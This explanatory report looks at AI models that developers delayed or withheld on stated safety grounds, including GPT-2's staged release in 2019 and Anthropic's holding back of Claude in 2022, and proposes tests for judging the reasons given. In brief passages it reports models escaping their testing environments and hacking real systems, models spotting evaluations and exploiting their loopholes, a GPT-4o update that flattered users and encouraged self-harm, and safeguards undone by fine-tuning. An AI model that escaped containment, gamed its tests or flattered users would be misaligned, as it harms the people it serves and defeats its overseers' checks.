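# AI models delayed or withheld on stated safety grounds, 2019 to 2026

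## What counts as holding a model back, and how a stated reason can be tested

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data. The company that trains it, its developer, usually starts selling it once it works well enough. Since 2019, several developers have sometimes finished a model and then, citing safety, postponed its release, offered it only to chosen users or kept it to themselves. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a program that writes text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a pause on new releases in November 2026. Most of these decisions concern frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time.

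Outsiders have trouble judging a developer's claim that it delayed or withheld a model for safety, because they mostly can't see its test results, launch schedule or finances. A model withheld because it is dangerous looks to them much like an unfinished one, and calling a product too dangerous to sell is also a way of advertising it. This report calls the reason a developer gives in public its "stated ground", whether or not it caused the delay.

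### Decisions that go by the name of delay

Some news coverage of Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) confused a delay in training a model with a delay in releasing one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reported that the company had paused the release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while testing continued, and put off training its next model by about six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied the six weeks to the public release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described a training delay under a headline about a release. Someone who read only these headlines could think Anthropic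 had held back a finished model for six weeks, when it had not yet trained the model in question. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguished the training delay from the release pause.

The plainest kind of withholding is to postpone the general release of a working model. General release means making the model available to any customer or member of the public who signs up. Staged release is a compromise in which the developer publishes weaker versions first and stronger ones later, and studies their effects in between. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, finds no standard length for these intervals but estimates that serious research on social effects takes at least weeks, and sometimes years. A gap of a few days is therefore hard to defend as time for study.

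Under limited access, only people the developer has chosen or vetted can use the model. *Structured access* (2022) describes controls on who may use a system and for what, and controls that stop users from altering it or building their own version. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small, selected group and widening it as problems come to light. But companies also try out ordinary products on a few customers first, so limiting access counts as withholding only if the developer would otherwise have made the model generally available.

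A developer can also release the product without one capability. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, block them with a classifier, or leave the feature off. This is probably the cheapest way to hold something back, because customers still get nearly everything and the company keeps most of its sales.

A company that withholds a model from the public may still use it heavily in-house, where outsiders can't see it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats such internal deployment as a major source of both benefit and risk, and warns that companies may increasingly cut back on outside releases for competitive gain. Public use leads to public complaints, and companies often respond to them with improvements. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds no equivalent check on internal use.

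The earliest way to hold a model back is to postpone its training. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, a company would stop certain research and development whenever a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, and its competitors would stop related work too. Outsiders can hardly observe such a pause. Tech Trenches, a sceptical personal newsletter, argues in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run or will see the day it starts.

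The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It commits signatories to judging separately whether to continue developing a model, whether to place it on the market and whether to use it. If they find the risk unacceptable, their options include not releasing the model, restricting it, withdrawing it and recalling it, though withdrawal and recall do not work for some models.

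### Open weights and access through a company's servers

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Most commercial developers keep the weights on their own servers, where they run the model and answer users' requests over the internet. This lets the developer monitor traffic, block a user, add a filter or restore an older version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and returned to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

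With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, and the developer loses all of those controls. Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the sharing site Hugging Face. If OpenAI stopped offering it, the downloaded copies would still run. Users can switch off any filter that comes with such a model. They can also fine-tune it (train it a little further on their own examples) until it stops refusing harmful requests. Researchers have tried to build models that resist such fine-tuning, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites work in which fewer than 100 training examples undid the protection.

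More caution makes sense before releasing an open-weight model than a hosted one. The developer of a hosted model can monitor it after release and correct problems, so a long delay needs an explanation of why monitoring would not be enough (the harm might come too fast, for example, or be too large to put right). The developer of an open-weight model can act only before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise concludes that every step before release matters more because nobody can take the release back.

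The line between offering hosted access and releasing the weights is not always firm, because a staged release depends on the company keeping the weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service, with the weights to follow. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days later.

### The hazards that developers cite

Misuse, where people do harm with a model that works as designed, is the most familiar hazard. Amodei names cyberattacks and biological weapons. Solaiman, writing when models were weaker, lists faked images and disinformation.

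A model can also behave harmfully when nobody intends it to. GPT-4o's flattery is a mild example, and loss of control is an extreme one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes both loss of control and unreliability as malfunctions. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026 models from several companies escaped their internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective.

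Developers have also worried that a striking release may push rivals to build faster and test less. Amodei argues that his company, Anthropic, can do more to raise the industry's safety standards if it leads, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

A decision that addresses one hazard may do nothing about another, so it matters which hazard a developer has in mind. Vetting users makes sense against misuse but does much less against a model that misbehaves on its own. Keeping such a model in-house leaves it running on the company's own network, which may be where it could do the most damage. If the concern is a race between developers, announcing an unusually capable model and then declining to sell it still tells rivals what is possible, so not announcing it would work better. If the decision doesn't fit the hazard, that is some reason to doubt the stated ground, even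 before looking at other evidence.

### Four tests of a stated ground

The first test, and often the easiest to check, is whether the reason was on record when the developer made the decision. Dated safety policies, test reports, regulatory filings and internal messages disclosed in court can help show this. A reason that first appears after a launch date has slipped deserves less credit. Anthropic had already said in the share prospectus it filed on October 26, five weeks before Amodei's essay, that it was delaying a training run to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches, a newsletter hostile to Anthropic, cites the filing and accepts that the company did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing cannot confirm the original date, which rests on the company's word.

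The evidence test is whether published tests or outside results show the hazard. Developers report many of their results in a system card, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Findings from independent evaluators count for more because those evaluators have less to gain from a particular result. But testing before release has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

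They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This reason rests on ignorance. It can justify caution, but if the tests were poor enough, it would justify the same caution about a harmless model. So a lack of published evidence counts only weakly against a developer in the first weeks, particularly where the details would help an attacker. It should count for more once outsiders have had the model for a year.

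A developer that intends to release a model once it is safe should be able to say what would count as safe enough. The condition test therefore checks whether the developer named a condition for release and met it before releasing the model. Some safety policies supply part of the answer through a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for extra safeguards. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes companies' if-then commitments of this kind as often relatively vague, thinly justified and openly preliminary, but defends them as first drafts that companies can try out and improve. That seems fair for a young field, but if a condition is vague, no one can show that a developer failed to meet it. Amodei said that Anthropic might extend its training delay if it was "not satisfied" with its progress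 by January, which gives a date but no measure of progress. Outsiders could more easily check a promise to wait until external testers had failed to get past a filter in a thousand attempts. The European code similarly requires developers who go ahead to explain why they find the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

A delay that does well on all these tests may still have had another cause. The most common rival explanations are an unfinished product, scarce computing power, legal risk, competition and publicity, and each tends to leave evidence. If the product was unfinished, the version that finally ships should be noticeably better at ordinary work. A company short of computing power will probably also ration its existing products. Legal risk may lead a company to release a model in some countries but not others, although this motive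 overlaps with safety because the injuries that could lead to lawsuits are also safety concerns. Competition is harder to distinguish from safety. Solaiman observes that developers withhold training code and technical details over concerns about competition, intellectual property and misuse, and the withholding looks the same whatever the reason.

Sceptics most readily explain a delay as a bid for publicity, but that motive is hard to prove. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches adds that index funds had to buy the stock that same day, so nobody can say how much of the rise the essay produced. The revenue and standing a company loses by delaying are relevant because few companies would give up much of either for a headline.

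A delay is verifiably safety-driven if outsiders can check the safety reason and no other known cause explains the delay equally well. A delay can fall short of this standard even when the developer's stated reason is true, because the developer published too little.

### Sincerity, correctness and effect

People who argue about these delays are often arguing about different things. Some doubt that the company believed its own warning. Others think the company believed it but that the danger was imaginary. Still others accept that the company was sincere and the danger was real, but doubt that waiting helped.

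A stated reason is sincere if the decision-makers believed it, even if they also had other motives. Quartz wrote that an earlier Amodei essay read like both a threat assessment and a positioning statement, and it could well have been both. The timing of the reason and the rival explanations bear most directly on sincerity. The evidence test bears on whether the reason was correct, meaning that the model could do what the developer feared and that someone would have come to harm. A sincere company can be wrong about the danger, and a cynical one can happen to hold back a model that is truly dangerous.

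Whether the delay reduced the harm is the hardest to establish, because there is no actual earlier release to compare it with. An absence of harm after a delay is equally consistent with a successful precaution and a false alarm. It helps to know what anyone did with the time and whether the same ability was available elsewhere. The European code takes availability into account by exempting a model from its security rules if it is less capable than one anybody can already download.

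Suppose a company trains a model that writes software. In March it publishes a test in which the model broke into 40 of 100 practice networks, and it postpones general release until a classifier stops 95% of such attempts. In June a rival launches a similar product. The company releases its own model a week later and publishes no new figure for the classifier. The stated reason passes on timing, because it was on record from the start, and on evidence, because the test showed the hazard. It fails on the condition for release, because the company never showed that the classifier had reached 95%. Competition explains the end of the delay better than safety does. The company may still have been sincere in March and right about the danger. Whether the three-month delay reduced the harm depends on what the owners of real networks did with the warning.

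## GPT-2: OpenAI's staged release of a text generator, 2019

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. A user typed an opening and the program continued it, sometimes for a page or more. OpenAI trained it on text from 8 million web pages. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, also called weights. The full version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. The model is long obsolete. By May 2024, a programmer could train the smallest version from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024).

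### What OpenAI kept back, and why

OpenAI's post *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. Its seven authors included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director. With the post, OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for generating text and the smallest of four versions of the model. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. It did describe how it had gathered the data, by following links that Reddit users had posted and other users had rated well, so a capable team could try to rebuild what OpenAI had withheld.

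OpenAI's stated reason was that people might misuse the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and produce spam and phishing messages (which trick people into giving up passwords or money). People were already doing all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that a program would let them do it "at scale", because each extra article or message would cost almost nothing.

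OpenAI gave this reason on the day of the decision. Nearly a year earlier, it had written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, so the reason was not an excuse for a missed launch date.

The evidence in February was much weaker. OpenAI showed hand-picked samples and acknowledged their limits. The model usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample. About half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical subjects. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI came closest to demonstrating misuse with a version it had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, which wrote new reviews with a chosen star rating. Otherwise, OpenAI wrote that it could "imagine" malicious uses, but it had no test showing that GPT-2 made any of them cheaper or more effective.

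### "Too dangerous to release"

In its post on GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", called the decision an experiment, and added, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Many people remember OpenAI calling the model too dangerous to release, but that phrase does not appear in the post. Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, attributed that judgment to the developers in the headline and first sentence. BetaNews' *OpenAI's 'deepfakes for text', GPT2, may be too dangerous to be released* was a little more careful.

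The headline reported a finding about GPT-2, whereas OpenAI's post described a precaution taken under uncertainty. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later compared the two and called the headline "overwrought". OpenAI also gave a second purpose that most headlines left out. It believed that AI researchers would eventually have to decide which results to withhold, a question biologists and computer security researchers had been debating for years, and it wanted GPT-2 to serve as a case study.

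OpenAI bears some responsibility for the coverage. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, the company emailed journalists before it published the post, and stories about an AI too dangerous to release appeared the same day. OpenAI could probably have predicted those headlines when it briefed the press about software it was withholding because of malicious uses. Commentators used the phrase "too dangerous to release" again in 2026, when Anthropic restricted a model called Claude Mythos Preview.

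### From a refusal to a timetable

In February OpenAI said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months, without promising to release the full model. It first used the term "staged release" in a May update to the post, together with "partnership-based sharing", which gave selected researchers early access to the larger versions. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance, which seems right.

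| Date in 2019 | Version released | Share of full size | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters | 8% | Published the technical paper and the code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | about a quarter | Published sample output from all four versions; began sharing the larger ones with partners |
| August | 774 million | half | Reported on the first six months; published a model legal agreement for sharing |
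| November 5 | 1.5 billion | all | Published a detector for GPT-2's output |

Older accounts give the first two sizes as 117 million and 345 million parameters, which OpenAI later explained was a miscount. The date of the last release comes from ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019).

The stages came about three months apart, which left time for at least some real research. OpenAI never set a measurable condition for moving from one stage to the next. In May it listed the factors it had weighed, including how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, how soon others would build something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. It judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full model, and thought many others could already train its equal. All of that is reasonable, but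 an outsider could not have used the list to predict when the next version would appear.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published in August, came closer to naming a condition for the full model's release. OpenAI now planned to release it "in a few months", and wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan, but did not say how bad a finding would have to be.

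### What the research found between the stages

Clark had told reporters in February that many people outside OpenAI were better at working out how the model could be used maliciously, BetaNews reported. By August, four institutions were studying the model. Cornell University tested whether readers believed its text. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether the model's output was still detectable after fine-tuning, and the University of Oregon worked on ways to measure the model's biases. Irene Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI and elsewhere gathered the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which they posted in August and revised in November, after the final release.

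Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell showed people news articles, some written with GPT-2 and some taken from the New York Times. In one group of readers, 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for the real ones. OpenAI wrote that results like this made it more cautious. The comparison favors GPT-2, though, because a person generated the samples and periodically picked some to show readers, to imitate a real disinformation operation. The 72% is therefore little evidence of how credible articles from an unattended program would be, and OpenAI's warning in February had been about cheap mass production by such a program.

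For OpenAI's final decision in November, Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from different sizes of the model on a scale of 10. The 355-million-parameter version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The larger increase, 0.65 points, came with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had released in August. OpenAI concluded that the last step added little, which made it more inclined to release the full model. That reasoning is fair for the November decision alone, since anyone could already download the 774-million version. But if a developer compares each version only with the one before and keeps the steps small, every step will look harmless, however far the last version is from the first.

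**Detection.** OpenAI built its detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model, to distinguish GPT-2's output from the web pages used to train GPT-2. The detector caught about 95% of the text from the full model. OpenAI thought this rate was too low for a detector to work alone. In August, it had estimated that a practical system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

Detection accuracy of 95% is not enough when few posts are machine-written. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them from a machine, and the detector is wrong about 5% of posts of either kind. It would catch 9,500 of the machine's posts but also flag 49,500 by real people, so about five out of six flags would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990, which a team of moderators might manage.

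OpenAI also found that larger models' text was harder to detect, and that training a detector on such text made it more accurate and more robust. Fine-tuning the model or changing its sampling method could lower the detector's accuracy again. Publishing the detector helped researchers, but OpenAI acknowledged that it also gave forgers a way to test whether their text would be detected.

Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 into models that produced synthetic propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. Detectors did poorly on individual passages, but the researchers found that these tools could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that a group was using a text generator.

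This result was the most direct evidence for OpenAI's original fear, and it applies specifically to publishing weights, because anyone who downloads them can repeat the fine-tuning. It does not show that the propaganda would have persuaded anyone, or that extremist groups lacked people to write it. OpenAI knew of the result when it released the full model. The company had said that a partner's findings could change its plan, so an explanation of why these did not would have been useful.

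OpenAI also monitored how people used the versions of GPT-2 it had released, watching for misuse. By August it knew of useful applications, including tools for completing computer code and correcting grammar. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or cases of anyone doing it. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. A well-funded government operation, which some observers considered the most serious danger, would have been the hardest to detect. Still, smaller versions circulated for nine months with no known victim, which is some evidence that the fears in February were overstated, at least for a model of this quality.

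### Other people build it too

In February 2019, OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but said that withholding the model would limit who did so at first and give others more time to discuss the consequences. The delay could last only until someone else built and published an equivalent.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of the teaching and research group fast.ai estimated that reproducing the model would take about 80 graphics processors for a month. Renting them would cost roughly $50,000, and perhaps double that once mistakes were counted. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors for about $20,000. He expected at least a couple of months to pass before anyone succeeded. He worried about who the delay would stop, because a foreign government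 planning to disrupt an election could easily find $100,000, while the small organisations that might study or counter such a campaign often could not.

By August, six months into the staged release, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size version, though they were under no obligation to hold it back. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington had built a similar model, Grover, and withheld its largest versions. Hugging Face decided against releasing a large GPT-2, and AI21 Labs published only a small variant of its own text generator. Connor Leahy, who had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy by himself, also withheld it after discussing the question with others. He reported in *Addendum* that his model performed significantly worse than the original.

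Later in August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a 1.5-billion-parameter replica of GPT-2 that anyone could download. Both were master's students in computer science at Brown University, according to the university's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). *OpenGPT-2* describes how Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues adapted the code for Grover, changed its training objective to match GPT-2's, and rebuilt the dataset from Reddit links, removing duplicates and very short pages. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000, the same as Howard's figure. On most test datasets, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

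The two students wrote that they had no previous experience of language modelling, and argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the work being difficult. They had two co-authors at Brown, working code from another laboratory, and computing time donated by Google, so their result doesn't quite mean that anybody could have done it. But a hostile group with some money could have found substitutes for all three.

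Their replication does not show that OpenAI was wrong in February, since OpenAI had asked for time and got six months. But the case for waiting any longer was much weaker, because a forger who wanted a text generator of this size could now download one. Withholding the original until November probably gave the public little or no further protection.

OpenAI seems to have largely agreed. When it published the full model, it noted that others had released larger language models since August. It said it had kept to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". It called this schedule its "original staged release plan", although the plan dated from May. By OpenAI's own account, the last part of the delay served the second purpose in the February post, the experiment in publishing, more than the first.

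### The dispute among researchers

According to Howard, most academics who worked on language reacted badly to the February announcement. Some thought GPT-2 was nothing special, since it was mainly a larger version of an existing model, and others thought OpenAI was keeping it secret to attract attention. Howard thought the first complaint missed the point, because every layperson he had spoken to about the work was amazed.

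Hugh Zhang, an editor at the magazine The Gradient, made the fullest objection on scientific grounds in the magazine's open letter *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He warned that if a leading laboratory stopped sharing its models, others would follow, and researchers could no longer check each other's claims or build on each other's work. He also doubted that secrecy was the right protection, because a forgery, unlike a nuclear weapon, works only on people who don't suspect it. Photoshop did little damage, he argued, because everybody knows that photographs can be altered. By that reasoning, the safest course was to let as many people as possible see what GPT-2 could do.

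*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply also published in The Gradient, rejected both the comparison with Photoshop and the assumption that wider access to AI is always good. The comparison does seem weak when the problem is volume. A reader who knows that machines can write product reviews still cannot tell which of 500 reviews are honest, and if she stops trusting all of them, the honest reviewers lose too. Zhang's narrower proposal has held up better. He accepted that a short delay might be sensible and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date. Doing so in February would have answered many of the complaints about secrecy and made the experiment easier to judge.

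Others thought the extra risk from releasing GPT-2 was small. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher whose post Zeus News reproduced, agreed that realistic machine-written text posed some danger to society, but said he had considered the danger real since 2015, when he trained a program to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. Zhang pointed out that OpenAI's showpiece, a news story about talking unicorns, gave the animals one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He saw no sample that a malicious person could have used unedited. He later corrected the letter to acknowledge that the unselected samples were closer in quality to the selected ones than he had thought.

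Cohen went further, telling MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting their own output. OpenAI's finding that detectors improve when trained on larger models' text supports his claim. But in May OpenAI had published sample text from all four versions, with about 250,000 samples for each version and setting, so researchers could train a detector on the full model's output six months before they could download the model. Until then, only OpenAI's partners could fine-tune the full model as an attacker might and test their detectors on the result.

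The most common accusation was that OpenAI was seeking publicity, and it is also the hardest to settle. Lipton noted that the big news stories appeared at the same time as OpenAI's own post and thought the company had probably orchestrated them. IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* also recorded complaints about self-promotion. The advance email shows that OpenAI wanted coverage, but a laboratory that sincerely wanted a public debate about publishing would have wanted it too. OpenAI had attention by the evening of February 14, and the months of partnerships, detector work and reports that followed brought much less of it, which suggests that attention was not its only aim.

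OpenAI replied to most of these critics that its decision was also a rehearsal and shouldn't be judged only by the danger of GPT-2. Clark told MIT Technology Review that if researchers built artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), they would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle risky research. Since there were none, OpenAI had to create one. Practising on a model that can do little harm makes sense, but this defence makes the original warning less important, and people warned about a model that turns out to be mostly harmless may pay less attention next time.

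Several outsiders saw the staged release as useful practice but were not convinced by the decision to withhold GPT-2. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, thought staged release did little good for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute had staged the release of Grover, praised the intention but questioned "all the fanfare". Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, an industry body to which OpenAI belonged, called it a useful experiment. The newsletter item *How to Share Dangerous AI* supported staged release as a possible form of gatekeeping but acknowledged that withholding the model had annoyed many researchers.

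Clark later became more doubtful about this kind of reasoning. Looking back on GPT-2 in remarks that Willison quoted in June 2024, he said it is hard to predict how severe a future risk will be, and called this "a big problem" when people use imagined risks to justify current policy. He still stood by one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor AI more systematically.

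## Claude and Google's LaMDA: two chatbots held back before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and millions of people were soon using it. At least two other companies, Anthropic and Google, already had chatbots. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude earlier that year, and Google had demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021 without letting the public use it. Both companies gave safety reasons for waiting. Anthropic was worried about how its rivals would react to a release, while Google was mainly worried about the answers LaMDA would give.

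### When Anthropic had Claude

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees, did not announce Claude in 2022, so the history of its decision to hold the model back depends on what its staff said later. The earliest known public account is *Core views on AI safety*, which Anthropic published on March 8, 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT's release. Anthropic wrote that a first version of Claude was ready by spring 2022, and that it had chosen to use the model for safety research before offering it to the public. The company said it had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

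Other accounts give slightly different dates. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, has described an internal version that staff used in Slack, an office messaging program, and dated it to March 2022. A June 2026 Reuters report, republished by Inside Retail, dates Claude's training to "early 2022". But in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, Perrigo wrote that Anthropic had just finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, when Amodei decided against releasing it, about three months before ChatGPT came out.

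These accounts may all be roughly right. Developers usually keep training a chatbot after the first version works, so staff could have been using one version in the spring and Amodei could have been deciding whether to launch a better one in the summer. The length of the delay depends on the starting date. Anthropic launched Claude on March 14, 2023, a year after the version Mann described but only about six and a half months after the end of August 2022.

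That launch was also fairly small. *Introducing Claude* (Willison, 2023) lists two versions, Claude and Claude Instant, available through a web chat page or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Anthropic still chose who could use them, and opened Claude to the general public only with Claude 2, on July 11, 2023.

### The fear of a race

In February, Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reported Amodei's most explicit account of the decision, which he gave on the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic had feared that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave the company too little time to make its systems safe. He also called the choice "very commercially expensive".

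The danger he described came from other companies and did not depend on Claude itself being harmful. If Anthropic had put an impressive chatbot on sale, its rivals would have seen that people wanted one and rushed out their own with less testing. Anthropic would then have had to keep up with them, leaving it less time for safety work.

Amodei had given Perrigo much the same reason in 2024, and said Anthropic had also wanted to continue its internal safety testing. He was less sure of the decision then: "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said, "but it's not totally clear-cut."

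No known public document from 2022 records this reason. On the podcast Amodei called the decision "well documented", but the 2023 post supports him only in part. Anthropic described competitive races there as a general danger of rapid progress and did not connect them to Claude. It mentioned Claude when explaining why it rarely published research that makes AI more capable, as an example of being careful with "demonstrations of frontier capabilities". That passage suggests Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers, which is close to what Amodei said later. But Anthropic published the post six days before it launched Claude, when it had an obvious incentive to explain the delay favorably.

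Roose (2023) gave a different reason in the first detailed press account, the New York Times article *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*. He reported that Anthropic never released the 2022 version because employees "feared how it might be misused". Roose had spent several weeks at the company, so his account deserves some weight, and people at Anthropic may well have had both worries.

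The two reasons imply different conditions for release. If Anthropic mainly feared misuse, it should have waited until its safeguards were good enough, whereas if it mainly feared starting a race, it could release Claude once another company had started one, even if the safeguards had not improved. Anthropic's actions fit the second reason better. Amodei told Kamath that once another company had released a chatbot, Anthropic concluded that the race had begun and "now we can release our model". Fear of misuse seems to have mattered more for Claude 2. Roose wrote that it took months to release, partly because the staff who attack a model to find its faults kept discovering new ways it could be dangerous.

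Anthropic's silence in 2022 also fits a fear of starting a race, and it makes publicity a poor explanation for the delay.

It is harder to rule out that Anthropic wasn't ready. The company had about 50 employees in the summer of 2022. A year later it had 160, and Roose found its engineers still finishing a ChatGPT-style interface and worrying that new users would overwhelm the servers. A mass launch in August 2022 would have been even more difficult. But Anthropic could have sold Claude to a few business customers without a polished interface or many servers, and it didn't do that either. So a lack of readiness might explain why Anthropic didn't launch a chatbot for the general public that summer, but it doesn't explain why the company released no product at all.

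### The rumour that reached OpenAI

Anthropic did not manage to keep Claude entirely secret. By March 2023, people who followed AI safety were repeating a rumour that OpenAI employees had seen or heard about Claude and that this had led to ChatGPT. If the rumour was true, Claude helped start the race that Anthropic was trying to avoid.

This was little more than guesswork for three years, until a Reuters report in June 2026 gave it much better support. Four unnamed people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had been working on a "super-assistant" and had considered launching it alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Then, in mid-November 2022, rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to hurry out a chatbot of their own. One of the four remembered a sudden deadline of two weeks.

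Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, an article on the third anniversary of the launch, is consistent with this. It describes Altman as hoping to beat a competitor to market while some employees worried that the product was unfinished. Neither account shows that Anthropic leaked anything deliberately. OpenAI has not confirmed that Claude was the reason for its hurry, so the evidence that it rushed is stronger than the evidence for why.

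Anthropic's defenders replied in 2023 that OpenAI was responsible for its own choice to release ChatGPT, and that Anthropic had still given up the attention and investment a public launch would have brought. They ranked a developer's options by how much each speeds up the field, from least to most: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, demonstrating it, and selling it to everyone. They placed Anthropic in the middle of this ranking, when it could have sold its model to everyone.

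Critics accepted the ranking but pointed out that an act can be harmful even if worse ones were available. A company's competitors often only need to learn that something works, and they probably will learn it when a few hundred people work in the same small industry.

Both sides can be right, because they compare what happened with different alternatives. Amodei, who told Kamath that "probably the world gained a few months", compared it with a launch in 2022. If Anthropic had launched Claude at the end of August, the public race would have begun three months earlier, so his estimate is reasonable. The critics compared it with a world in which OpenAI never heard of Claude. OpenAI might then have kept to its plan to launch in March 2023, and the race would have begun about three and a half months later than it did. Anthropic may therefore have delayed the race by three months by not releasing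 Claude, but brought it forward by slightly more by building Claude where competitors could hear of it. These figures assume that OpenAI would have kept to its March plan and that no other company would have moved first, and no one can check either assumption.

Amodei has also said that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models" in 2022. If so, OpenAI did not need to hear about Claude to know that chatbots worked, but it learned from the rumour that another company might launch first. Since Anthropic had decided not to launch, the rumour may have caused a race against a product that was not about to appear. If Anthropic had said publicly that it would not release Claude first, it might have calmed its rivals or alerted them sooner.

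Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, co-wrote a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that treated the delay as a message to other developers. The report is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that commit someone because they would lose something by backing down. It argued that Anthropic made its commitment to safety more believable by giving up revenue to hold Claude back than it could have with a statement alone. Altman reportedly objected to the report, which also criticised OpenAI, a few weeks before the board briefly dismissed him in November 2023.

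The cost of the delay does make it more likely that Anthropic was sincere. But the delay could not reassure Anthropic's rivals in 2022, because they knew at most that it had a chatbot, not that it was holding one back. It could influence them only after March 2023, when they were already racing. The delay did more for Anthropic's reputation. Perrigo found that many people concerned with AI safety saw it as proof that the company put safety ahead of money.

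### A promise not to push the frontier

The delay also contributed to a belief that Anthropic had promised never to be publicly ahead of its competitors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talks with Amodei thinking the company had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. The writer Gwern Branwen formed the same impression from a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. As he understood the policy, Anthropic would build models as good as anyone's for its own research but sell only second-best ones, and would wait for another company to move first.

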